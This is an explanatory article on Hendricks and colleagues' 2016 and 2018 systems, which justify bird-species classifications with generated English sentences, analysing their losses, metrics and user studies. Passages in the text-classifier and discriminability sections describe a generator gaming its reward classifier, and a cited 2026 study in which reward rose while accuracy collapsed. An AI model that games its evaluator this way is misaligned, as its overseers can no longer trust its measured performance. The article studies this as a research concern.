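# Lisa Anne Hendricks's early work on explaining image classifiers in words

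## What it means to justify an image classification in words

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a long-necked waterbird, a bird classifier may return "western grebe" and nothing else. Only someone who already knows grebes can check this answer. Between 2016 and 2019, Lisa Anne Hendricks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues built systems that add a reason in English. In their standard example, the bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye.

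*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) presents the first of these systems. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) adds a component that checks each phrase of a sentence against the photograph. Hendricks's doctoral thesis, *Visual Understanding through Natural Language* (2019), joins the two systems and adds tests with users.

According to her CV, Hendricks came to Berkeley in 2013 with a degree in electrical engineering, wrote her thesis under the computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell, and left for DeepMind in 2019. Zeynep Akata, a co-author of both papers, worked at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany and then at the University of Amsterdam, and spent time at Berkeley as a visitor. In her thesis, Hendricks credits Akata with shaping her thinking about explainable AI. The 2016 team already had most of what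 it needed. Hendricks, Darrell, Jeff Donahue and Marcus Rohrbach had worked together on a network that writes captions, and Akata and Bernt Schiele had helped collect a large set of sentences about birds. Both papers acknowledge funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which ran a program on explainable AI. The National Science Foundation also supported the 2016 work, and Hendricks held a graduate fellowship from the Defense Department.

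### From photograph to sentence

The classifier in these systems is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each apply many small filters to the output of the layer below. A filter is a grid of learned numbers that gives a high value, or activation, wherever its input matches a certain pattern. By the upper layers, the network has turned the photograph into a fixed-length list of numbers called the feature vector, and the last layer converts this vector into a score for every label. The vector in the 2016 system has 8,192 entries, and the classifier that supplies it names the right bird species 84% of the time. A person can't read a reason from these numbers, but a second network can take them as input, which is how image captioning works.

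The captioning network behind Hendricks's explanations is LRCN, which Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, introduced for video as well as still images. It treats a caption as a chain of small classification problems: given the image and the words so far, which word comes next? To keep track of the words so far it uses LSTMs (long short-term memory units), networks that process a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory from step to step. At step $t$ the memory $c_t$ is

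$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

where $g_t$ is new content, which the unit computes from the current input and its own previous output, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The "forget gate" $f_t$ and the "input gate" $i_t$ hold values between 0 and 1. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old memory and one near 0 wipes it, so the unit can learn how long an earlier word should go on affecting later ones.

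The version of LRCN that the explanation systems use stacks two LSTMs. The first receives only the previous word. The second receives the output of the first together with the feature vector, and gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Generation begins with a marker for the start of a sentence. The system picks a word from the probabilities, feeds it back in as the previous word, and repeats until it picks the marker for the end. During training the network gets captions that people wrote, and its weights shift so as to reduce

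$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I)$$

where $I$ is the image and $w_t$ is the word the human writer used at position $t$. Every word counts the same in this sum. A caption network gains as much from predicting "with" as from predicting "red", and the formula has no term for whether the finished sentence would help anyone tell one bird from another.

Good captions were also weak evidence that the network had connected its words to things in the picture. Hendricks recalls that when LRCN and its rivals appeared, researchers could not tell whether such models had learned separate concepts like "cat" and "chair" or only a general mapping from images to likely sentences. A much cruder method that copied whole captions from the training set scored competitively on the standard tests. Explanation systems built on captioning models have the same problem.

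### Introspection and justification

In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues distinguished two ways to explain an image classification in words. An introspective explanation describes how the model arrived at its output. Their example is that the bird is a western grebe because "filter 2 has a high activation". A justification cites visible evidence that fits the output, such as the bird's red eyes, and is not meant to describe the model's computation. They built a system that produces justifications because these may be more useful to people without detailed knowledge of computer vision. They also expected justifications to win trust, citing a 1981 study of physicians' attitudes to computer consultation for the view that users are more likely to trust a system that can justify itself. In 2018, Hendricks and colleagues again chose justification and called their sentences rationalizations.

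The distinction, and the argument from non-experts, come from a 2014 workshop paper by Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown on "justification narratives". *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) makes the case at length. The expert systems of the late twentieth century followed explicit rules, so listing the rules they had applied was often enough to explain a decision. Modern models have no such rules to list, and their workings are numerical and unintuitive, so even a doctor who knows a disease thoroughly will learn little from inspecting the weights. Such users need "a narrative not about the model, but about the evidence".

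Biran and McKeown's own narratives nonetheless start from the model. They used linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a learned coefficient and add up the results to score a class. A feature's *effect* on a prediction is its coefficient times its value. Its *importance* is the coefficient times the feature's average value among training examples of the class, which is the effect one would normally expect. A feature with high importance is normal evidence if its effect is also high, and missing evidence if its effect is low. Missing evidence may be a sign that the prediction is wrong. Templates then put these roles into plain English. In an experiment, the narratives significantly improved people's judgments of whether a prediction was correct.

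Hendricks kept Biran and McKeown's aim but changed the method. Her sentence generator is a second network that learns what to mention from human descriptions of birds. It receives the classifier's feature vector and chosen label, but not which entries in the vector raised the score for that label. Biran and McKeown's justifications may look similar, but they take their evidence from the calculation that produced the decision. Most of the later criticism stems from this difference.

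Hendricks treats justification as one type of explanation, but Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), who write about algorithmic decisions that affect people, distinguish the two. In their usage, an explanation describes how a decision came about, and a justification offers reasons meant to make it acceptable.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the classifier's decision, as distinct from how convincing it sounds. A sentence about a red eye can be true of the bird and typical of the species but still be unfaithful if the classifier relied on the water in the background.

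### Description, definition, explanation

Hendricks and her colleagues specified what makes a good justification by comparing three kinds of sentence. A description is based on the image alone, a definition on the label alone, and an explanation on both. In the notation above, a description model learns $p(w \mid I)$, a definition model $p(w \mid C)$ and an explanation model $p(w \mid I, C)$, where $w$ is the sentence and $C$ the class. Hendricks illustrated the difference with a western grebe and two photographs of a Laysan albatross, a seabird of similar coloring.

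| Photograph | Description | Definition | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western grebe, on the water | Large; white neck, black back; in the water | Pointed yellow beak, white neck and belly, black back | Long white neck, pointed yellow beak, red eye |
| Laysan albatross, on the water | Same as for the grebe | Hooked yellow beak, black back, white belly | Hooked yellow beak, white neck, black back |
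| Laysan albatross, in flight | Large and flying; black wings, white belly | Same as for the other albatross | Large wingspan, hooked yellow beak, white belly |

The description of the grebe is accurate, but it also fits the floating albatross word for word, so it gives no reason to choose one label over the other. The definition of the albatross has the opposite fault because it stays the same for every photograph of the species, whatever the bird is doing and whichever parts of it are visible. The explanations change with the photograph and still name a feature that tells the species apart, such as the red eye for the grebe and the hooked beak for the albatross.

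A sentence that justifies a classification should meet two criteria. It has image relevance if it mentions only what is visible in this particular image, and class relevance if it mentions features that set the class apart from others. Class relevance depends more on the whole sentence than on single words. Many birds are black and several have red eyes, but Hendricks and colleagues note that an all-black bird with a bright red eye points to the bronzed cowbird. Training a captioning model word by word does not directly optimize for class relevance, so the 2016 system added a discriminative loss.

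A generator can easily satisfy either criterion by neglecting the other. It can achieve image relevance by mentioning only features it is unlikely to get wrong. "Brown feathers and a brown crown" may accurately describe a roadrunner, but it also describes many other brown birds. The opposite failure, a description that fits the class but not the image, is harder to notice and comes from giving the generator the predicted label. The label helps when the image alone leaves unclear whether a red patch is an eye or an eyebrow, because one is likelier for the species. But if nearly all the western grebes in the training photographs have red eyes, the generator can do well in training by predicting "red eye" from the label alone. Most of the resulting sentences will be true, but when a photograph hides the bird's eye, the explanation will still present a red eye as definite evidence.

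In the 2016 experiments, a definition model, which received only the label, produced the same sentence for two photographs of downy woodpeckers and gave both birds a red spot on the head. Many downy woodpeckers have one, but only the first of these birds did. The full system, which also received the image, mentioned the red spot for the first bird and a black and white striped head for the second. Access to the image does not guarantee an accurate description, though. Hendricks discusses how captioning networks exaggerate the regularities in their training data. If 70% of the training pictures show a man, for example, a network might mention a man in 90% of its captions for new pictures. Hendricks and colleagues wrote in 2018 that class relevance and image relevance often conflict, and built the phrase-critic to catch sentences that did not match the picture.

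### The birds and their sentences

Birds suit this research because their species look so much alike. In fine-grained classification, which means telling apart closely similar categories, a plain description of an image rarely justifies its label. Both systems use the Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011 dataset, or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, about 60 for each. Each photograph has a species label and points marking roughly where the body parts are, but no boxes around those parts.

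The sentences came later, from Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*. They hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected ten sentences for each photograph, nearly 118,000 in total. (The number per photograph is five in Hendricks's 2016 paper and ten in her 2018 paper.) Workers had to write at least ten words about the bird's appearance, without using figures of speech or mentioning the background, what the bird was doing, or the name of the species, even if they knew it. Nobody told them which species they were looking at. They had a diagram with labels for parts such as the tarsus (the lower leg), so even people who knew nothing about birds could write in some detail.

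Reed and colleagues wanted the sentences for a different task, recognizing species for which a system has seen text but no labeled photographs. Their best model matched photographs to 50 such species with 56.8% accuracy, using the average of all the sentences about each species. Together, the sentences therefore carry a good deal of information about class, but a single sentence carries much less. When the same model searched for photographs of a species, 48.7% of its top 50 results were right if it used all the sentences about that species, and 20.7% if it used only one. Many of the sentences are accurate but would fit several species.

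These descriptions have an obvious gap as explanations. A worker who does not know that the bird is a western grebe, or what else it might have been, cannot say which of its features identify it. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the sentences give details of the birds but do not explain why an image belongs to a class. They used the sentences anyway for practical reasons. The usual alternative was a checklist of attributes, which requires experts to fill in, contains terms like "spatulate bill shape" that lay readers find hard to interpret, and needs revision whenever someone adds a species. XAITK's *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*, a page in a software toolkit for explainable AI, presents the absence of expert explanations as an advantage, because the method can then work on any fine-grained dataset whose images come with ordinary descriptions.

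The systems therefore learned to explain without training on any examples of explanations. In the 2016 system, each sentence has a fixed opening made up of the predicted label and the word "because", and the trained network generates only the description that follows.

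## The 2016 model: rewarding sentences that identify the class

The 2016 system starts from the numbers inside a bird classifier. The classifier is a version of VGG, a widely used convolutional network, with different layers near the end. It multiplies the output of every filter in the top convolutional layer by the output of every other filter to record which pairs of visual patterns occur in the same spot. This produces about 250,000 numbers per photograph. *Compact Bilinear Pooling* (2015), which Trevor Darrell co-wrote, introduced a way to approximate them with 8,192. After fine-tuning, the classifier is 84% accurate on the bird photographs with either set of numbers.

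Hendricks and colleagues fed these 8,192 numbers to the sentence generator. Other captioning systems took their features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos of many kinds of objects. Those features are less likely to capture details such as the color of a bird's eye.

The generator's second input is the classifier's predicted label. To a network, "western grebe" is an arbitrary index, so Hendricks and colleagues represented each species as a vector, a list of numbers. They first trained a plain description model, LRCN with the bird features, and recorded the state of its LSTM as it produced sentences for the training photographs. They then averaged the states for each species to get its vector, so birds that people describe in similar words should get similar vectors. They tried several other ways of representing the label, and this one worked best.

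From here the system works as LRCN does, one word at a time, except that the second LSTM receives the label vector along with the image features at every step. The relevance loss is LRCN's training loss with the species $C$ as an extra condition. In slightly different notation, Hendricks and colleagues print it as

$$L_R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{examples}}\;\sum_{t}\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I, C)$$

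where $N$ is the number of training examples in a batch. They use this sign in the preprint, the published paper and the thesis, and each time go on to minimize the sum. But the logarithm of a probability is zero at best and falls as the word becomes less likely, so minimizing this sum would teach the generator to avoid the words people used. A minus sign is missing. Their diagram of the system calls the term a cross-entropy loss, which does have the minus sign, so the slip is probably only in the printed formula.

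### The discriminative loss

The relevance loss compares the generator's predictions with a human-written sentence word by word, while the discriminative loss scores a whole sentence after the generator has produced it.

The score comes from a text classifier, a single-layer LSTM that they trained to name the species from a human sentence alone. For a generated sentence $\tilde{w}$, the reward is the probability that this classifier gives to the true species:

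$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$$

The text classifier never receives the photograph, so it has to identify the species from the words alone. Hendricks and colleagues froze its weights while they trained the generator. If both networks had kept training, they could have learned to use a phrase such as "small beak" as a code for one particular warbler.

The text classifier identifies the right species for 22% of human-written sentences it was not trained on, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species. Hendricks and colleagues think the figure may be low because many of the sentences that Reed and colleagues collected would fit several species. For example, not every worker mentioned the bronzed cowbird's striking red eyes. But when a worker noted a little red and yellow in the wing of a mostly black bird, the text classifier gave the red-winged blackbird a probability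 of 0.99. The reward therefore favors details that distinguish a species from the others. Hendricks and colleagues considered training the text classifier on field guides as well, but they would have had to match the guides' vocabulary to the workers'.

The two terms combine into one quantity to minimize:

$$L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average reward over the sentences the generator might produce, and $\lambda$ sets how much that reward counts. In the notes to their code, Hendricks and colleagues recommend weights of 110 for the relevance loss and 20 for the discriminative loss, giving a $\lambda$ of about 0.18, and add that the balance can affect performance substantially. They first trained the generator on the relevance loss alone, then added the discriminative loss once the generator could write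 a passable sentence about a bird.

### Learning from sampled sentences

A neural network normally learns by working out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Sampling a word breaks this calculation. A small change in the weights might raise the probability of "red" from 0.30 to 0.31, but the word the generator picks is still either "red" or something else, and the reward for a given sentence stays the same. What does change smoothly is how likely the generator is to produce that sentence. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, makes use of this:

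$$\nabla_W \mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right] = \sum_{\tilde{w}} R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W\, p(\tilde{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w})\right]$$

The symbol $\nabla_W$ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to the weights $W$. The second step holds because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. There are far too many possible sentences to add up the middle expression, but the one on the right is an average over sentences that the generator itself produces, so a sample is enough for an estimate. For one sampled sentence, with the reward written out as a probability, the gradient of the whole loss is

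$$\nabla_W L_R - \lambda\, p(C \mid \tilde{w})\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w} \mid I, C)$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the second term makes the sampled sentence more likely, in proportion to its reward.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the photograph shows a cardinal and the generator can write only two sentences. It writes "a red bird with a black face" with probability 0.2, and the text classifier gives this a reward of 0.60. It writes "a small bird with a short beak" with probability 0.8, for a reward of 0.02. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.136. The small-bird sentence comes up four times as often, but the update gives the red-bird sentence 30 times as much weight each time it comes up. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the red-bird sentence becomes more likely and the small-bird sentence less likely. By the time they are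 equally likely, the average reward has risen to 0.31.

Both sentences may be true of the bird, but the reward would still be 0.60 if a leaf hid the cardinal's face, because the text classifier takes only the sentence as input. Only the relevance loss connects the words to the photograph, and only indirectly, through what people wrote about similar pictures.

### Five models compared

Hendricks and colleagues trained five generators to find out which parts of the system mattered. The description and definition models each take one input. The explanation-label model takes both the photograph and the label but trains without the discriminative loss. The explanation-discriminative model trains with that loss but does not receive the label. The full model has both inputs and both losses.

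Hendricks and colleagues measured image relevance with METEOR and CIDEr, two standard scores that compare each sentence with what people wrote about the same photograph. METEOR counts matching words and accepts synonyms. CIDEr counts matching short phrases and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. For class relevance, they computed CIDEr against all the human sentences about the species (class similarity). They then did this for all 200 species and recorded where the correct one ranked (class rank, where 1 is best). These scores cover only photographs that the classifier labeled correctly, though the same trends held for the rest. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs from best explanation to worst.

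| Model | Input | Discriminative loss | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank | Bird watchers' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Image | No | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | Label | No | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Explanation-label | Image and label | No | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | Image | Yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
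| Full model | Image and label | Yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full model has the best score in every column. The discriminative loss raises CIDEr more than any other metric, by 10 points for a generator without the label and 12 for one with it. This is a little surprising, since the loss does not reward similarity to human sentences. It probably happens because CIDEr gives more weight to rare phrases, and phrases describing the features that set a species apart tend to be rare. For the bronzed cowbird, the description model produced a sentence about a nearly all-black bird with a short pointy bill, while the sentences from both models with the discriminative loss included a red eye.

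The class label helps with class relevance more than with image relevance. Adding it to the description model improves the average class rank from about 24 to 18 but raises CIDEr by less than 3 points.

The photograph seems to contribute the least. The definition model gives every bird of a species the same sentence, yet it beats the description model on every measure, including METEOR and CIDEr, which are meant to capture image relevance. It also beats the explanation-label model, which uses the photograph too, on both class measures and in the bird watchers' judgment. When Hendricks and colleagues added the discriminative loss to the definition model, it reached a CIDEr of 51.7, a class similarity of 48.8 and a class rank of 15.5. One fixed sentence per species therefore achieves about two-thirds of the full model's gain in CIDEr over the description model and four-fifths of its gain in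 class similarity, and access to the photograph accounts for the rest. METEOR and CIDEr are also a weak test of image relevance here, because most photographs of a species show its usual features and people describe them in much the same way.

The bird watchers' preferences were mild. Five ranks average 3, so the full model's mean of 2.78 was only slightly better than the middle. The text of the March 2016 preprint by Hendricks and colleagues ranks the description model second, but its table ranks the definition model second, at 2.92, and the description model fourth, at 3.11. The published paper corrects the text. With 91 photographs, random orderings would often produce a gap as large as the one between the full model and the definition model. The full model's lead over the description model is somewhat less likely to be due to chance. Both judges were friends of Hendricks, who thanks them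 in her thesis. The three models that receive the label took the top three places, and the explanation-discriminative model came last even though it beat the description model on every automatic measure. In the judges' rankings, the discriminative loss helped only when the generator also had the label.

### A text classifier as judge

In the 2016 paper, the text classifier identified the right species from 59.13% of the full model's sentences, compared with 22.32% of the description model's and 22% of the human ones. In her thesis, Hendricks gives lower figures, 54.38% for the full model and 14.74% for the description model, perhaps because she had retrained the models.

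The generator learned from human sentences, but its own sentences identify birds more than twice as well. One reason is harmless. Unlike the workers who wrote the human sentences, the generator receives the label, and it has learned what people usually mention about that bird. The thesis figures support this, since the definition model's sentences reach 38.08% even though it never trained against the text classifier.

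The rest of the gain is harder to interpret. With both inputs, adding the discriminative loss nearly doubles the accuracy, from 28.70% to 54.38%. But the text classifier that measures this improvement also supplied the rewards. A generator that knows the species and is rewarded when the classifier identifies it can learn phrases that the classifier associates with the species, whether or not they describe anything visible in the photograph or would mean anything to a person. For this reason, Hendricks and colleagues called the classifier's accuracy an unfair metric and introduced class similarity and class rank. The full model also leads on those two, so its advantage can't come entirely from the quirks of one classifier. A sentence listing features typical of the species would score well on both, though, even if the bird in the photograph lacked them.

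In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) called part of this problem label leakage, which occurs when an observer can tell the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the input. They penalized leakage in training, whereas the 2016 method rewards something very close to it. Leakage is not a fault in itself, since a sentence that justifies calling a bird a grebe ought to point to grebes. By their estimate, human explanations in two datasets leaked the answer about 85% and 97% of the time. But when a judge reads only the sentence, a high score doesn't show whether the sentence gives a good reason or just restates the label.

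One remedy is to score the sentences with a classifier that wasn't used in training. Hendricks tried this in her thesis by turning the phrase-critic from the 2018 system into a species classifier. The five models then scored almost the same, from 63.6% for the description model to 65.6% for the full model. The earlier gain may still be real, because this classifier also receives regions of the photograph and may recognize the bird from those, whatever the sentence contains.

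*Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) reports a cleaner check on a similar method, which rewards a caption when a retrieval model can use it to pick out the right image. A second retrieval model, with the same design but trained separately, gave very similar accuracies, so the captions had not adapted to one particular retrieval model. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) suggests alternating between several retrieval models during training to reduce the risk of such adaptation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a related failure in another setting, where a generator trained on an evaluator's judgments kept earning more reward late in training while the accuracy of its answers fell sharply. Including true answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented this collapse. The relevance loss may have steadied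 the bird sentences in a similar way, since it kept pulling the generator back toward what people had written.

### What people could identify

Hendricks and colleagues also tested whether the sentences helped people. They took 200 photographs, one for each species, and paired each with a photograph of a bird that, according to the thesis, came from a similar species. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a generated sentence and chose the photograph it described. They chose correctly 56% of the time with sentences from the full model and 52% with sentences from the description model.

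These figures are close to 50%, while guessing would have produced about 19%. An image counted as correct only if at least four of the five workers chose it, and five workers who each have a 50% chance of guessing right will reach that level of agreement on the right photograph in only 6 cases out of 32. Both kinds of sentence therefore carried a good deal of usable information. The difference between them is four percentage points, or eight of the 200 photographs, which could easily be due to chance.

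Measured by the text classifier, the full model's sentences were more than twice as informative as the description model's. But the classifier had to choose among 200 species, while the workers only had to choose between two photographs, a much easier task for which a plain description of the colors may be enough. Some workers may also have missed the significance of a detail that a bird watcher would have caught. Still, theirs was the only 2016 test in which people had to use the sentences to identify a bird, and it gives little sign that the discriminative loss helped them.

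### Changing the label

The generator receives the classifier's label, so it also writes a reason when the label is wrong. In one of several cases shown in the published paper, the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, and the generator produced "a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak". Hendricks and colleagues considered this sentence relevant to the photograph, and noted that the definition model's sentence for the cactus wren mentioned the same coloring and spots.

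In the March 2016 preprint, Hendricks and colleagues had swapped the labels on purpose. They took photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, and generated a sentence for each photograph under all three labels. The features that the generator named were these:

| Photograph | Labeled "Baltimore oriole" | Labeled "cliff swallow" | Labeled "painted bunting" |
|---|---|---|---|
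| Baltimore oriole | Black head, orange body, black wings and tail | Black crown, black throat, white belly | Red belly, green head, yellow throat |
| Cliff swallow | Black head, small beak | Black crown, brown wing, white breast | Red belly, blue head |
| Painted bunting | Orange body, black head, orange beak | Black body, red throat, white belly | Red belly, green head, yellow throat |

The photograph clearly has some influence. Under the label "Baltimore oriole", the generator mentions orange for the oriole and the bunting but not for the swallow. Hendricks and colleagues found further evidence in the oriole labeled as a painted bunting, because the red and yellow in its sentence are close to the bird's real yellow-orange. But the generator wrote the same sentence for the painted bunting itself, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The researchers concluded that some labels, including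 "painted bunting", carry strong information about the class and heavily influence the sentence. Under that label, the generator gave the cliff swallow a red belly and a blue head, though neither color was in the photograph.

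## The 2018 model: checking each phrase against the image

The 2016 generator could mention a red beak when describing a cardinal because cardinals usually have one, even if the photograph didn't show it. In 2018, Hendricks and colleagues kept this generator and added a check on its output. Their system writes many sentences about a photograph, tries to locate in the image every feature they mention, and keeps the sentence that best fits the image. They argued that users would lose trust in a system that named features the bird did not have.

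### From 100 sentences to one

The generator samples its words, so repeated runs on one photograph give different sentences. The 2018 system collects 100 of them. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) prints some of the sentences an earlier version produced for a photograph of a Brewer's blackbird, whose white eye distinguishes it from other black birds. One described "a black bird with a white eye and long pointy black beak", and another described a shiny blue bird with a yellow eye.

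A rule-based program then cuts each sentence into attribute phrases. It labels every word with its part of speech, then looks for adjectives before a noun ("red and orange head") and for a noun followed by a verb and an adjective ("feathers are speckled"). The first blackbird sentence yields "black bird", "white eye" and "long pointy black beak".

The next step is grounding, which means locating the image region a phrase refers to. Ronghang Hu had developed the grounding model with other colleagues. It was trained on Visual Genome, a large and varied collection of photographs with labeled boxes around the things in them, but not on the bird dataset. The model proposes a set of boxes, turns the phrase into a vector, compares this vector with the visual features of each box, and returns the best match with a score.

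The grounding model, which locates phrases in an image, returns a box even when the image doesn't contain what the phrase describes. Given a picture of a man without a backpack, it placed a box for "blue backpack" near his shoulder. A box therefore doesn't prove that a phrase is true, and the score is hard to interpret on its own. A correct match for "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct match for "yellow eye", because a belly has a less definite outline. If something partly hides the bird, all the scores tend to drop. A system that averaged the scores could prefer a false statement about an eye to a true one about a belly. When Hendricks and colleagues tried averaging, it selected a sentence describing an eared grebe as having both a white eye and a red eye.

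The phrase-critic learns to interpret these scores in context. For each phrase, it receives the words, the visual features of the box and the grounding score. An LSTM processes the phrases in order, and a small two-layer network converts the result into one score for the whole sentence. For the blackbird, the sentence that mentioned a white eye ranked first at 1.46, and the one about a blue bird ranked last at −2.88. The top sentence described a long beak, while the third, at 1.32, described a short one. The critic separated the colors clearly but hardly distinguished between the two beak lengths.

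Grammar needs a separate check, because a bird with a long neck and a red beak also matches "a long neck, long neck, and red beak". Hendricks and colleagues measured fluency by the logarithm of the probability that the generator gives to the sentence, $S_f$, and combined it with the critic's score, $S_r$:

$$S = \mathbb{1}(S_f > -5)\; S_r$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A value of −5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%, so at most 148 different sentences can pass for any one photograph. Taken literally, the formula gives every disfluent sentence a score of 0, which would be higher than the critic's negative scores in most of the published bird examples. The procedure described in the accompanying text avoids this problem by discarding the disfluent sentences first, then choosing the remaining sentence with the highest critic score.

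### Training on false sentences

To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues needed true and false sentences about the same photograph. They used the human descriptions as the true ones. A description of another photograph often did not work as the false one, because it was either too different from the true one to teach the critic much or so similar that it was true of both birds.

Hendricks and her colleagues made false sentences by flipping attributes, or changing a color, size or object in a true sentence. "Red head" might become "black head", and "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak". They made ten such sentences for each photograph. Since much of a flipped sentence may still be true, the critic has to detect the part that is wrong.

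Swapping an attribute makes a phrase false only if the old and new attributes exclude each other. A bird with a red head doesn't have a black one, but a bird with a yellow belly may well have a yellow beak too. Some of the supposedly false phrases were probably true, and the critic would have learned to give them low scores.

Training uses a margin ranking loss, which compares the critic's score for a true sentence, $S^{+}$, with its score for a false one, $S^{-}$:

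$$L = \max(0,\; S^{-} - S^{+} + 1)$$

Suppose the true sentence scores 0.8 and the false one 0.3. The loss is 0.3 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.5. The critic has ranked the two correctly, but the true sentence leads by only 0.5, and the loss falls to zero only when the lead reaches 1. Training keeps pushing the scores apart until they reach that gap, for example at 1.3 and 0.3. If the original scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.5.

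Adding ten points to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a score means little by itself. The winning blackbird sentence scored 1.46, while the critic's choices for six other birds in the 2018 paper scored between −7.51 and −14.52. Hendricks and colleagues describe the critic's scores as normalized and comparable, but the loss only compares sentences about the same photograph. The scores are therefore enough to choose among 100 candidates, but they don't show when all 100 are bad and the system should give no explanation.

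### Checking the phrases with people

Hendricks and colleagues tested the critic on 2,000 photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each phrase in the chosen sentence described something visible in the picture. A phrase counted as correct if at least two of three workers agreed, and a sentence counted only if all its phrases were correct. For comparison, the researchers also chose sentences by fluency alone and by average grounding score. The paper contains two sets of results for whole sentences, one in a table and one in the text:

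| How the system chose the sentence | Correct phrases | Fully correct sentences (table) | Fully correct sentences (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 76.64% | 52.10% | 51.49% |
| Average grounding score | 76.32% | 49.85% | 47.74% |
| Phrase-critic | 77.96% | 61.97% | 59.67% |

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues left this discrepancy in the published version without explaining it. Hendricks's thesis repeats only the figures from the table. With either set of figures, the critic raises the share of fully correct sentences by 8 to 10 percentage points over fluency, far more than chance would explain with 2,000 photographs. Nearly two in five of the critic's sentences still contain an error.

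The improvement in single phrases is only 1.3 points. A smaller test in the 2017 abstract, with 100 photographs, had suggested a larger improvement, from 79% to 85%. Hendricks and colleagues think the gain is greater for sentences because the critic learned to compare whole sentences. This could concentrate the remaining errors in fewer sentences, because the critic can find a candidate with no mistakes for an easy photograph, while every candidate for a difficult one may have several. If all the sentences had the same number of phrases, the published percentages would imply that 58% of the phrases were wrong in the faulty sentences chosen by the critic, compared with 49% in those chosen by fluency.

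The critic may also have chosen shorter sentences. If each phrase independently had a 78% chance of being correct, 61% of sentences with two phrases would be fully correct, but only 47% of those with three. Choosing shorter sentences could therefore produce much of the gain without making the phrases more accurate. The paper's six example photographs show no clear preference for shorter sentences, but six is too few to tell, and Hendricks and colleagues do not report the average number of phrases per sentence.

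They also do not measure the class relevance of the explanations the critic selects. The critic's training rewards true statements, whether or not they help identify the species, so the critic could favor safe phrases such as "black bird". The candidates come from a generator trained with the discriminative loss, which limits this risk. In the examples, the critic often keeps a distinguishing feature, such as the red spot on a red-winged blackbird's wing. But the 2016 measures of class similarity and class rank would have shown whether explanations lost useful detail as they became more accurate.

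Hendricks and colleagues also checked how often the dataset's point for a body part fell inside the box for a phrase that mentioned it. For heads, this happened 74% of the time with the critic's sentences and 59% with those chosen by fluency. For eyes, choosing sentences by their average grounding score did best, at 61% compared with the critic's 57%. The same grounding model drew all the boxes, so these differences come from which phrases each method selected. When workers compared explanations with and without boxes, they found those with boxes more informative in 42% of cases and saw no difference in 49%.

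A box can help a user see where an explanation went wrong. One photograph shows a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, holding a red fruit in its black beak. The critic chose a sentence that described the bird as having a red beak. The grounding model had put the box in the right place, but the critic attributed the fruit's color to the beak. Here the most fluent sentence would have avoided the error, because it mentioned only a long pointy bill and a speckled belly and breast.

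### Finding one wrong word

To see whether the critic worked on other subjects, Hendricks and colleagues used the FOIL dataset. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*. They took human captions of everyday photographs and replaced one noun in each with a related noun for something not in the picture. A system must decide whether a caption is correct and, if it isn't, find and replace the wrong word.

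Hendricks and colleagues retrained the critic on FOIL's true and false captions. To find the wrong word, they removed each word in turn and picked the one whose removal raised the critic's score the most. To correct it, they tried every word on a fixed list and kept the one with the highest score. For a picture of a woman walking past a train, the critic scored the correct caption 0.71 and the version with "boat" 0.25.

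| | Judging the caption | Finding the word | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.00% | 23.25% | 1.38% |
| Best earlier model on each task | 64.14% | 38.79% | 22.16% |
| Grounding scores alone | 56.68% | 39.80% | 8.80% |
| Phrase-critic | 87.00% | 73.72% | 49.60% |

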